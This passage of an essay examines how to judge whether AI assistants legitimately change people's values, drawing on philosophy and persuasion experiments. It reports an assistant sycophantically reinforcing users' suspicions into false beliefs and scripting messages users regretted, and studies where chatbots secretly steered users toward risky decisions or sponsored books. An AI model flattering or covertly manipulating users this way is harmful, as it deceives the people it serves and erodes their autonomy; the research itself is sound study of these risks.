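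False beliefs usually grew out of Claude's enthusiastic agreement with something the user already suspected. They tended to become more elaborate as the conversation went on, and most users kept believing them. For actions, Claude most commonly wrote a complete script, such as a message to a partner, and the user sent it as written. Some of those users came back and expressed deep regret. One summary of such conversations includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

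The finding that no value judgements had actually been distorted is much weaker than it sounds, because the method could detect a case only if the person recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone might regret a judgement months later, or might never notice that the AI's judgement had replaced their own. Sharma and colleagues compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. The method would miss the younger brother, because he is content with his new view.

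Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time. But there are only four levels, so a system that answered "mild" every time would also be within one level of every rating except "severe". The data cover a single company's product, and that company employs two of the four authors. Each conversation appears in isolation, so the data would not show a habit of deferring that developed over months.

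Claude's ordinary conversations are not kept for long, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June, though it stayed below 10%. The cause is unknown. Conversations on risky topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the increase was gradual, which doesn't fit a sudden change in the product. People may have grown more willing to confide in an AI. They may also have submitted fewer negative ratings as the models made fewer simple mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

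Users gave more approval than average to conversations with disempowering potential. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a person had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but stayed above average when a person had adopted false beliefs. (Unlike the December sample, the rated conversations included a few cases of people adopting judgements that weren't theirs.) Approval therefore seems to fall mainly when people notice that something has gone wrong.

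Developers often train assistants on human preferences, so Sharma and colleagues also tested whether this training might encourage deference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to choose among 32 answers to each. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering replies were. So the model did not reward deference strongly, though raw user ratings might have, and it did not discourage deference either.

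### What kind of trend would count as evidence

The rise in 2025 would not be enough to show that people are deferring more, because it comes from conversations that people chose to rate, and the kind of person who sends ratings may have changed. A judge should look for a reversal test repeated each year with the same questions, bare verdicts and a fresh random sample. With 1,000 people a year, a change of less than about 8 points between two years could easily be chance, but a rise from 10 points to 30 over five years would be unlikely to be.

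Such a rise could still have several explanations. One is that fewer people now react against AI. If the first result came from 20% followers and 10% contrarians, and the last from 30% followers and no contrarians, the share of followers grew by 10 points, not 20. Asking some people for their view before they hear the assistant's verdict would help to separate the two groups, since contrarians move away from it.

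A second possibility is that assistants have improved and people have sensibly learned to rely on them. Researchers can test this by including factual questions and making some of the assistant's answers wrong. If people follow the correct answers more often than before and the wrong ones less often, they are learning when to trust the assistant, as Raz would recommend. If they follow both more often, they have stopped checking. Researchers can't score answers to moral questions this way, but they can tell the same story from two points of view and see whether people accept the assistant's verdict both times.

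The rise should also be larger among heavy AI users than among similar people who hardly use AI, because otherwise something else in society may be making everyone more deferential. The number of advisers matters too, because leanings that would largely cancel out across dozens of advisers can add up when most people defer to two or three.

Even a real rise in deference might be unrelated to the shift in values. Suppose 30% of the users who moved from loyalty towards freedom follow verdicts the assistant gives without reasons, and so do 30% of the users who did not move. Deference then doesn't explain who changed. If the figures are 60% and 20%, deference probably contributed to the shift, although people who had already changed for other reasons might also have come to trust the assistant more.

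The most direct check is to deliberately change the assistant people use, as the update did for the two brothers. Researchers would recruit consenting people whose values had moved towards freedom and give half of them an assistant that leans towards loyalty for three months, while the others keep their usual one. Everyone would first explain their view and apply it to an unfamiliar case, which is close to what Hills means by understanding. If those with the new assistant drift back towards loyalty and cannot name a reason for changing their minds, their earlier move towards freedom was probably deference too. If most of them keep their view and can answer the new assistant's arguments, the value is their own in the sense that matters here, even if they first heard of it from an AI.

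## Ask the people who changed whether they endorse the change

The younger brother took his view of family duty from his assistant without weighing the reasons, and a judge might count that against the shift. But suppose he learns how it happened, thinks about it for a month and says he is glad. This is reflective endorsement, a person's approval of their own change after considering it and how it came about. It deserves weight, but it is hard to get.

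### Why approval counts

The best-known argument for listening to the brother comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Many animals want things, but Frankfurt thought that only people want to have certain desires and to be rid of others. A person may also want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, such as the desire to concentrate on work. Frankfurt compares two addicts who both want a drug and also want not to take it. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, one wants the desire to abstain to prevail, while the other has no preference between the two desires. If the addict who wants to abstain takes the drug, she acts on a desire that she didn't want to prevail.

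If the man who moved abroad wants to be someone who puts his own freedom first, then on Frankfurt's account the new ranking is his own. If he keeps browsing flats in distant cities and wishes he could stop, the desire is more like the addict's craving.

But a desire about one's desires is still a desire, and it seems to need a third desire to approve of it, and so on. The philosopher Greenspan explains that Frankfurt stopped this regress with wholeheartedness, meaning a clear commitment at the higher level. Scanlon, also a philosopher, sees Frankfurt's work shifting over twenty-five years from the question of whether people's desires are their own towards an ideal of psychic health. Someone could reach that ideal through skilful manipulation and feel no inner conflict. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman therefore added a condition about the past, roughly that if the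 person had paid attention to how they were acquiring the desire, they would not have resisted. So a judge should ask people about how they changed as well as about the value they now hold.

A judge who condemns a change that an informed adult approves of can be accused of paternalism, meaning overruling people for their own good. The accusation is serious, but it doesn't excuse the developer. A surgeon who operates without asking does wrong even if the patient is glad of the operation. A judge can likewise fault a company without telling its users what to value. The accusation is stronger against some remedies, such as making the company retrain its assistant to favour family loyalty. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, point out that steering someone away from a considered personal choice can be paternalistic towards that person even if it is good for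 society.

People who approve of the change also can't speak for those who don't. If 80% of users are glad they changed, any complaints from the other 20% still stand, as do any from the ageing parents, who weren't asked.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Before the change, record what people value and which kinds of influence they would accept.
2. Afterwards, ask them what changed and why, before telling them anything.
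3. Tell them which system contributed to the change, which way it leaned and how it worked.
4. Give them the best case for the value they moved away from.
5. Have them spend a few weeks without the system.
6. Ask again, with separate questions about the new value and about how they came to hold it.

The record has to come first because people are unreliable about their own earlier views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). People then read some of the statements aloud and explained their answers. A hidden slip of paper had reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had opposed mass surveillance of email now appeared to support it. People accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Often they argued coherently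 for the opposite of what they had just said. Those who described their moral convictions as strong did no better than others at catching the reversals.

So an articulate defence of a new value is weak evidence that the person holds it for those reasons. Giving the defence may even strengthen the value. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in such experiments can come to prefer, within seconds, an option they only think they chose. Interviewers should therefore ask people to rate the value before asking for their reasons. However, the answers that Hall and colleagues reversed were only minutes old, and many people put the mismatch down to misreading. A value that someone has lived by for years is probably harder to swap, although they have also had years to practise defending it.

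The debunking research had the same trouble with order. In the original design, people gave their starting rating after setting out their evidence for a conspiracy theory, which might have inflated the rating. *Just the facts* included a version that asked for the rating first. The statement people rated also often contained their evidence, so a lower rating could mean that they had dropped one argument but kept the theory. To avoid this, the question used for the record should be how important family loyalty is to someone, with no particular reason for it included.

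A good record may not exist for a shift that took ten years. The closest substitute is a long-running survey of the same people, which would show what they valued but probably not which kinds of influence they would have accepted.

People have to give their accounts before the disclosure because it will colour what they say. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) revealed a chatbot's conversational strategies in stages during an interview, so the researchers could record how people understood the conversation before those people learned about the strategies. Approval before the disclosure shows little about whether the influence was fair. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people rated manipulative and neutral AI agents similarly for soundness, informativeness and how well they tailored their advice. The early answers are useful mainly for comparison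 with the later ones.

People can't reflectively endorse an influence they don't know about, so they need the disclosure, but it can also push their views. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that argued for a set position. Some first read a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present one side selectively. The warning cut the change in their views by 48%. In one of the two experiments, some people also learned which way the AI would argue, and this had no detectable extra effect. People's trust in generative AI in general did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made them warier of that conversation. The AI nearly always argued against a person's starting view, so this wariness kept people closer to that view, which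 is the right result only if the AI's arguments were bad.

Disclosure can also have no effect, as happened with users of the slanted writing aid. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers can give the same general warning to people who used a balanced assistant. If approval falls by 10 points in that group and by 12 among users of the slanted one, most of the fall in the second group comes from the warning itself.

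The opposing case matters because people may never have heard it. But presenting it could become another round of persuasion, as it probably did when a second AI talked people out of a conspiracy theory and left them believing it less than they had at the start. A fairer way is to give everyone the best case for each value, written by its advocates, in random order. If people's answers depend on which case they read last, they haven't settled on a view.

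Time without the system shows whether a value lasts once the system stops reinforcing it. In the dilemma study, the effect had almost disappeared by the next round. But people who miss a useful tool may be irritable or eager to have it back, which doesn't mean they endorse what it did. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who received emotional support from an AI became more likely to choose AI the next time, whichever kind of partner they had originally picked. Friends and social feeds will also keep passing along the assistant's views during the break. Researchers should therefore have a randomly chosen half of the participants keep using the system, so that they can tell what the break changed.

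Studies lose people at every step. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of participants who got no warning failed to finish, compared with 11.6% of those told which way the AI would argue, although a gap that size could be chance. People who regret a change may find the questions painful, or may have stopped using AI and so never appear in a sample of users. The most contented users may refuse to give up their assistant for a month. Suppose 1,000 people begin, 800 finish and 560 of those, or 70%, approve of the change. The true approval rate would be 56% if everyone who left regretted the change and 76% if everyone who left approved. A report should give both numbers. The sample should also include former users, since the people who told Claude they regretted following its advice may be among them.

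The last step asks two questions because the answers can come apart:

| The new value | How it came about | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | The best evidence of legitimacy that asking can supply |
| Approves | Objects | A complaint against the developer, but no reason to undo the change |
| Objects | Approves | Someone heard a fair case and has since thought better of it |
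| Objects | Objects | The clearest evidence of a wrong, and a reason to help the person change back |

A single question such as "Are you happy with how your views have developed?" would not distinguish the second row from the first. Many people would answer yes because they like their current views, and the developer could cite their answer as consent to its methods.

### The earlier self and the later self

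A man who valued loyalty at 30 might have been appalled by the life he defends at 40. Asking him at 40 favors his later values, while relying on a record of his earlier views favors the values he held then. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why it is hard to choose between them. Paul imagines someone who could become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that they love it and that no human could understand. The person can't know what it is like without becoming one, and would then judge it by a vampire's preferences. Paul's everyday example is having a child. Such experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Paul argues that people can rationally choose one in order to discover who they will become.

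That answer is little help with a shift caused by AI. The man asked his assistant about salaries and flights, and he never decided to find out what it would be like to care less about his parents.

Richard Pettigrew replies in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person facing such a choice should give some weight to the values of past, present and future selves. Suppose the earlier man would have scored a life abroad 3 out of 10 and staying at home 8, while the later man scores them 9 and 4. With equal weights, each life averages 6, so any extra weight for the earlier man favours staying and any extra for the later man favours going. An individual may be entitled to set those weights for himself, but a judge who set them for a whole population would in effect be choosing between loyalty and freedom.

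Elizabeth Harman, in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), warns against trusting the later self's gladness too much. A very young mother may be glad she had her child because she loves that child, even though she had good reason to wait. Similarly, the man abroad may have married there, and he can't wish he had never moved without wishing away his marriage. It would be unreasonable to expect him to regret the move, whatever the assistant did.

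The earlier self has no better claim to a veto. Nobody chose their first values either, and if the values people held at 18 always took precedence, education that changed those values could never be legitimate. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who work towards values they don't yet fully grasp, such as a student who takes a music class in the hope of coming to love music. At the start, the student can't judge the music properly but has chosen to try. This suggests asking people whether they were trying to change in the way they did. The man would probably say he wasn't, because he only wanted to know about flights.

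The earlier and later selves can answer different questions. The later self is better placed to judge the new value, because it knows what holding that value is like. The earlier self couldn't know that, but it could say quite well which kinds of influence it would accept, because that didn't require knowing where they led. Someone at 30 can say, "Argue with me as much as you like, but don't work on me without telling me." The record from the first step should contain that answer, and the judge can compare it with what the person later says about how they changed. People also change their minds about methods, as when a recruit who hated being shouted at comes to think the sergeant was right. But when a system used a method that people had ruled out, their later forgiveness should count for less than advance permission would have.

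### What happens when people find out

Several experiments have shown people an AI's methods before or during a conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr roughly halved a chatbot's effect by showing people its instructions in advance. Those people also rated the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot as less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the part of a language model in training, which made their odds of being persuaded 42% lower.

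The most detailed exposure of manipulation is in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful goal, such as making risky financial decisions. For about half of them, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, and labels then marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People who clicked on a label saw the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and its possible goal.

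Agreement with the belief the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the labels and by 3.3 with them. Yet 40.5% of the messages from people in the group with labels, including those sent before the labels appeared, showed no resistance, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. People were about six times as likely to dispute what it said as to challenge its motives. Those who resisted less also shifted more, though perhaps because they were easier to persuade in the first place.

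After the conversation, Smith and colleagues told both groups about the hidden goal and asked again whether the advice was accurate, balanced and worth acting on. Ratings fell in both groups. But the researchers did not ask people to rate the belief again, so it is unclear whether the 15 points disappeared once people knew the truth, which a judge needs to know.

The experiment also shows that the disclosure step would be hard to carry out for a real product. The labels were reliable because the chatbot wrote down which tactic it would use before each reply. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. Shen and colleagues studied conversations with 1,035 people and found that four automated methods for spotting manipulation did not predict how far people's beliefs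 moved. A list of tactics might therefore be accurate and still not explain why anyone changed. An honest disclosure would have to say so, and could rely more on comparisons between versions of the assistant.

One experiment did let people reconsider a choice after learning how they had been influenced. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes how 2,012 American e-book readers picked a book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Of the people using the search engine, which put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to push them. People could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Afterwards, the researchers explained the experiment, said which books were sponsored and offered the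 same choice again.

Where the chatbot had pushed sponsored books, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for the search engine. Most people stood by their choice, as Salvi and colleagues stress, but more than 60% had already taken the dollar and had nothing to give up. Of the roughly 460 people who had kept a book after the chatbot's persuasion, 73 (about 16%) gave it up, compared with 10 of 133 (about 8%) with the search engine. These figures include people who had picked a book that nobody was promoting, so the share of steered people who changed their minds may be higher.

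One group was told from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw those books labelled, but the share keeping their book still fell by 5 percentage points. They may have learned more from the debriefing than from the labels, or hearing about manipulation may have made them feel that they ought to object.

Choosing an e-book is very different from ranking freedom above loyalty, and the second choice came minutes after the first. Nobody seems to have run the whole procedure on a change in values. A study that did would recruit people whose values researchers had measured years earlier, including 500 who had since come to value freedom more while using an assistant heavily and 500 who had changed as much while hardly using one. Everyone would go through steps 2 to 6, with an equally full account of what had probably influenced them, such as an assistant, a group of friends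 or a new city. Where possible, they would take the break from that influence.

The second group is essential because people tend to approve of what they have become. If 85% of heavy users endorse their new value but 84% of the second group endorse theirs, the heavy users' endorsement does little to defend the assistant. The answers about how people changed would probably be more informative. If 75% of the second group accept how they changed and only 45% of the heavy users do, the heavy users have a complaint that most people who changed in ordinary ways don't. With 500 people in each group, the comparison would probably detect a real difference of 9 points or more.

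## Allow for change that produces its own approval

A survey of people who changed has a weakness that better questions cannot remove. A man who has come to rank freedom above family loyalty uses that ranking when he decides whether he is glad he changed. If an influence alters the standards by which people judge it, they may approve of it however it worked. This is self-endorsing drift, and the case against relying on approval has four steps:

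1. An influence alters what people value.
2. People judge the change by their altered values.
3. They therefore approve of it whether or not the influence was fair.
4. Their approval therefore cannot show whether it was fair.

The third step is doubtful, because someone can come to put freedom before family and still hate being tricked. People who come to value independence more even have a new reason to resent anyone who secretly influenced them. The argument applies in full only when an influence also changes what people think about influence. A shift towards obedience is a harder case, because people who think it right to follow someone wiser will see little wrong in having done so. Approval of the method therefore deserves least trust after a shift towards obedience or deference.

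Outsiders can check factual beliefs, so these beliefs show how wrong a person's approval of a change can be. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which Claude users acted on false beliefs they had adopted. Some lost money or damaged their relationships, but most kept believing, and some thanked the chatbot with phrases like "you've opened my eyes". If their values had changed instead, nobody could have told their gratitude from that of someone who had learned something.

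Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who act on values that are not their own may end up in situations that reflect those values. The longer they live that way, the more their surroundings will seem to confirm the change in their values.

### Sour grapes and implanted values

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Philosophers, following Jon Elster, call this an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to what is available. The fox now thinks he loses nothing by going without the grapes, but he thinks so only because he can't have them. His contentment therefore does little to justify whatever keeps them out of reach.

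AI could produce such preferences without arguing for anything. Suppose a woman's friends start spending their evenings with chatbots, and her choir closes for lack of singers. After a year she says she prefers her own company and an occasional chat with her AI assistant. She is sincere, and a survey would count her as endorsing a more independent life.

Adapting is not always a mistake. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner who injures a knee and comes to love chess seems to be a good example. But the runner and the woman without a choir would both say they are content, so the judge needs another way to tell them apart. One way is to bring the lost option back. If the choir reopened and she went every week, her preference for solitude had depended on not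 having a choir.

In *Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (2025) imagines an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind. Overnight and without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. In a version that Talbert (2009) discusses in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, she is called Beth and becomes a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If someone asked Beth whether she approved of her new character, she would probably say yes, because she would be judging it by the values the manipulators had given her.

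This could happen even if Beth could still reflect on her life. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, notes that manipulators could put the new values at the centre of a person's identity. Beth would then mostly use them to judge the rest of her life and seldom judge the values themselves. Weimer also describes "psychological twins", two people with exactly the same beliefs and desires, which one developed in the ordinary way and the other had implanted by brainwashers. A test that examines only what the twins now think must give the same answer for both.

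Some philosophers think people can be responsible for acting on their values however they acquired them. Mele quotes Frankfurt, who held that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then for the purpose of moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". Talbert argues that if Beth maliciously injured someone after others changed her values, it would be reasonable to blame her, because she would be acting from ill will whatever its origin. But someone could accept both claims about responsibility and still condemn the people who changed Beth. A judge of an AI-linked shift has to assess the influence rather than the changed person's responsibility.

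Beth's case is also far from a typical chatbot user's. Mele's formal condition applies to a sudden and radical change caused by recent manipulation without the person's consent. A shift that takes ten years is not sudden, it may be small for most people, and the users took part in it by asking questions and arguing back. A judge also can't just measure how closely a shift resembles brainwashing, because philosophers agree that brainwashing threatens people's control over their own lives but disagree about why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*. Beth's case shows that wholehearted approval can be worthless as evidence that a change was fair. How strong that evidence is in an ordinary case depends on how often people approve of unfair changes.

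### How much one approval is worth

Suppose that before hearing from anyone, a judge thinks a change equally likely to have been fair or steered. Suppose also that 85% of fairly persuaded people approve of their change and 80% of steered people do. (All the figures in this calculation are invented.) After one person approves, the probability that the change was fair is

0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.80) ≈ 51.5%.

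The approval has moved the judge's probability by 1.5 percentage points. Now suppose that someone who has not been exposed to the AI approves of 60% of fair changes and 20% of steered ones. That person's approval moves the probability to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 75%. The outsider approves less often, but their approval is stronger evidence because they approve of fair changes three times as often as steered ones.

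| Who judges the change | Approves if fair | Approves if steered | Chance it was fair after an approval | Chance it was fair after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who changed | 85% | 80% | 51.5% | 42.9% |
| Unexposed judge | 60% | 20% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Unexposed judge who looks only at the new value | 40% | 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Objections from people who changed are stronger evidence than their approval, but still weak, because steered people object only a third more often than fairly persuaded people. As the last row shows, an outsider who judges a change only by the value it led to provides no evidence about whether the change was fair, however little contact with AI they have had.

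Asking more people would not solve the problem, because nobody knows the approval rates precisely enough. If the rates were exactly 85% and 80%, a survey of 1,000 people could tell a fair shift from a steered one quite easily. But if approval of fair changes varies from 75% to 95% with the value and the wording of the question, either kind of shift might produce 80% approval, and even a survey of a million people would not help. The outsider's figures can be much less accurate and still be useful. Even if the true rates were 50% and 30%, an approval would still move the probability to 62.5%.

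Researchers could estimate these rates by showing judges changes whose history the researchers already know. Some could come from balanced classroom debates, and others from experiments in which a chatbot was secretly instructed to push people one way. Adding judges helps only if they think independently. Three of the outsiders in the table would raise the probability to about 96%, but three people from the same congregation might raise it little more than one would.

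### Ways out and what they cost

The endorsement survey already asks people how they changed, following the main condition of Christman's original theory. Mele (1993) quotes the theory's two other conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person's lack of resistance to a desire must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Weimer explains that Christman later made the test hypothetical, requiring that the person would not feel alienated from the value if they thought hard about it in light of how it arose.

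Weimer objects that Christman's test lets the person's present mind determine the answer. If a company steers someone into thinking obedience is a virtue, that person may be grateful to the company when they find out. To pass the test, a manipulator would only need to instil a little tolerance for manipulation along with the new value.

Still, learning the history does affect people. After Smith and colleagues revealed their chatbot's hidden goal, people who had seen no warning labels cut their ratings of its advice more than people warned earlier did on three of five measures, but they still rated it higher on all five. The study concerned advice from a few minutes before, and a value someone has lived by for years may be harder to give up.

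Christman's test also seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, as he acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. Other people can't easily supply that knowledge either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI developers should treat legitimate and illegitimate changes in people's moral preferences differently, but finds it hard to tell from an individual's choices why their preferences changed, even with repeated measurements. The judge therefore needs to establish the history of the change from the developer's records and the experiments on persuasion before asking anyone to react to it.

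A fair history would not make a value shift legitimate if people then became unable to change back. Weimer recounts Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately addicts herself to heroin to study it. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but can no longer get rid of her desire for the drug. Mele proposed that a person controls a desire only if they could shed it or do not rationally judge it best to shed it. Alice fails this test, but people who approve of their new value pass whether or not they could change back, so the test misses changes that produce their own approval.

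*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) sets a stricter standard, based on whether people have real alternatives, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. It warns that an AI acting on someone's stated goal could gradually narrow their ability to change that goal. A judge can look for this without relying on whether people approve of their new values. If 8% of people who came to value freedom in ordinary ways move back towards loyalty within a few years, but only 1% of heavy AI users do, something may be making it harder for the users to change back. The users may also have heard better arguments and have less reason to go back.

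### Judges and standards from outside the change

Evaluators can avoid relying on the altered values by asking people who do not use AI or by consulting records of an earlier generation's views. Both methods are biased towards old values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that conditions early in life shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. If so, older people will dislike part of almost any shift, even a fair one. People who avoid AI may also be unusual in other ways, such as being more religious or more suspicious of companies.

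The bias comes from the judges' values, though, and not everyone unexposed to the AI holds the old values. Researchers can recruit people who valued personal freedom highly before chatbots existed, along with people who still put loyalty first, and count a method as fair only when most people in each group accept it. They can also hide the direction of the change, for example by telling judges that an assistant mentioned the considerations on one side three times as often as those on the other, without saying which side. Hiding the direction works well for judging defaults, repetition and concealment, but badly for judging the quality of an argument, since nobody can assess an argument without knowing what it is for.

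A population can also write down its standards before a system spreads, just as a person can say in advance which kinds of persuasion are acceptable. People who have been steered then cannot loosen the rules to fit what happened to them. But the people who write the rules will make mistakes and fail to foresee some methods, and their successors will be stuck with those mistakes and gaps. Rules that nobody could change would also permanently favor one generation's values.

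Letting people revise the rules brings the same problem back more slowly. Suppose that each year a panel of ordinary users relaxes the standard slightly, and each year's panel finds the step reasonable. After twenty steps, the rules might permit methods that the first panel would have rejected. A sensible compromise is to allow revisions, but put people who hardly use AI on every panel and compare each new version with the original as well as with last year's. The panel then has to justify the total change since the original. If its reasons are good, the rules have improved, and the judge should use the new version.

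### Would people steered the other way approve as readily?

The three remedies so far are ways to find a better judge, while a symmetry check measures how easily a method produces approval, whatever value it promotes. Researchers would build two versions of an assistant that use the same methods, one leaning towards personal freedom and the other towards family loyalty. After six months, they would ask the people whose values each version had shifted whether they were glad of the change.

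If 84% of the people who moved towards freedom approve of the change, and so do 83% of those who moved towards loyalty, then approval seems to come with being moved by this method. The 84% is then no evidence in favour of freedom, and a developer cannot use it as a defence. If only 40% of the loyalty group approve, the 84% deserves more weight, because people did not simply approve of whatever change the assistant produced. Even then, people who moved towards freedom might have met with more encouragement because the surrounding culture favours it. Repeating the check in a country with more traditional values would help to show whether culture explains the difference.

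The experiments in which an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories come close to a symmetry check on factual beliefs. People thought better of the AI that promoted the theories, most of which were false, so their approval didn't show that it had treated them well.

Equal approval does not show that the method was unfair, however. Two good teachers with opposite politics might each leave their students grateful, and a symmetry check would give the same result for them as for two propagandists. The check shows how weak approval is as evidence in a given case, but judging whether the method was fair requires other evidence.

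Its drawbacks are mostly ethical. Researchers would be deliberately shifting people's values, some of them in a direction those people would have rejected at the start. They would need informed consent, but warning participants that they will be influenced would weaken the influence. Researchers could offer to help people reconsider afterwards, but some would decline because they were content with the change. A shorter study of minor attitudes would be safer but would reveal less about values that people have held for years.

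### Upbringing, education and moral progress

If producing its own approval were enough to discredit a change in values, many changes that seem legitimate would be discredited too. Parents shape children who are too young to consent, and the children later judge their upbringing by the values it gave them. Kanwal and Tran trace this kind of deliberate shaping back to Aristotle, who held that moral education should train desire through habit. They point out that democratic theorists see developing fairness and tolerance as a core task of institutions, and that public health workers try to change what smokers want. People who came to condemn slavery also judged their change of heart by their new values.

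The conclusion of the four steps is that approval is poor evidence of fairness, but a change can be fair even when the evidence for it is poor. People already treat upbringing this way. If adults who grew up in a closed sect say they are grateful, few outsiders take this as proof that the sect treated them well. People defend an ordinary upbringing by pointing out instead that the children also heard from grandparents, teachers and friends who disagreed with their parents, that they learned to argue, and that many of them grew up to reject part of what they had been taught.

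Children's first values also differ from values that replace earlier ones. Mele discusses the philosopher Michael McKenna's view that it is "just dumb luck" which values children start with, and that what matters is whether those values are so objectionable that the child can't act as a moral agent. Mele doubts that this is all that matters. If manipulators gave a nice little boy a rascal's values overnight and he was unkind the next morning, it would seem unfair to blame him, even though he had never been morally responsible for his earlier values. If replacing a small child's values matters, replacing those of an adult who has spent decades forming them presumably matters more.

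This reply is less useful for a shift that takes ten years, because some of the people affected were children when it began. A girl who has talked to an assistant since she was six may have no earlier ranking for it to replace. The assistant is part of her upbringing, so the judge should ask the same questions people ask about parents and schools. Did she hear from others who disagreed with it? Could she question what it told her? Has anyone her age rejected what it taught?

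The abolition of slavery was moral progress, and the case for it never depended on the approval of people whose values had changed. Enslaved people objected to slavery long before public opinion turned, and abolitionists often argued from principles that their opponents already professed, such as the equality of souls before God. A judge can look for similar support for a shift from loyalty towards freedom. Perhaps daughters had long complained that their families expected them to give up their careers to nurse their parents, and perhaps people who put loyalty first also believed in treating sons and daughters alike. Some real progress might require standards that nobody held before, and this test would miss it.

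The critic is right that nobody could judge a change if judges needed values that had no causes. Parents and schools shaped the outsiders in the earlier calculation too, but the influence being judged did not, which is why their judgment is useful. Courts exclude a defendant's relatives from the jury for a similar reason.

### When reflection leads to different places

A philosopher might hope to avoid all this by asking what people would value if they had full information and unlimited time to think. On one popular theory, people should value whatever these idealized versions of themselves would care about. A shift would then be an improvement if it brought people's values closer to those of their idealized selves, whether or not they now approved of it.

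Reflection might lead the same person to different values depending on which books they read first or whom they met while reflecting. Someone also has to decide how the reflection works, such as how much weight to give consistency when it conflicts with strong feeling, and any such choice favours some values over others. A procedure that taught people obedience would probably also convince them that it was a good way to discover their values, so choosing the procedure people endorse afterwards doesn't avoid the problem of change that produces its own approval.

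Researchers can at least test whether reflection closes the gap in a particular case. Suppose people whose values AI shifted towards freedom score 40 for loyalty on a 100-point scale, and similar people who did not change score 60. Over six months, the two groups separately study the best cases for freedom and loyalty. If both groups finish near 42, people who never used the system have come to share the new ranking, which is strong support for it. If both finish near 58, the shift probably depended on something people reject after thinking about it. If the groups stay at 40 and 60, reflection has not shown that either is mistaken.

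In that last case, the judge should not announce that AI has corrected people's values or corrupted them, because there may be no fact about which it did. The two groups may still agree on some standards, for instance that nobody should leave a sick parent without care and that a company should not hide its assistant's leanings. The judge can apply those standards without favouring either side. The population should then choose how to rank loyalty and freedom, so the power test matters most here. A shift that people could still undo calls for much less intervention than one that has closed off the alternative.

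## Find out who chose the values and who answers for them

If a population should decide for itself how to rank loyalty and freedom, it matters whether somebody has already biased its choice. The man with the job offer can allow for his aunt's advice because he knows she favours family, but he doesn't know why his assistant keeps bringing up what he owes himself. Someone at the company may have intended this, or it may be an accident of training. Whoever judges the shift has to find out which before holding anyone responsible.

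### How a model comes to lean

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and it picks up the writers' preferences along with their language. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that models strongly favoured whichever of two currencies humans preferred, even though a chatbot can't spend either. If people who moved abroad write more about their choice than people who stayed near their parents, a model may learn more reasons for going than for staying.

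Developers then adjust the model using ratings, which can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose raters compare two replies to the man, one that puts his wishes first and one that puts his parents first, and prefer the first 55 times out of 100. A common method scores the replies so that the gap between them is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. It then trains the model towards higher scores, with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. If the model used to give each reply half the time, the odds of the first reply after training are

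e^(0.2 ÷ β) to 1,

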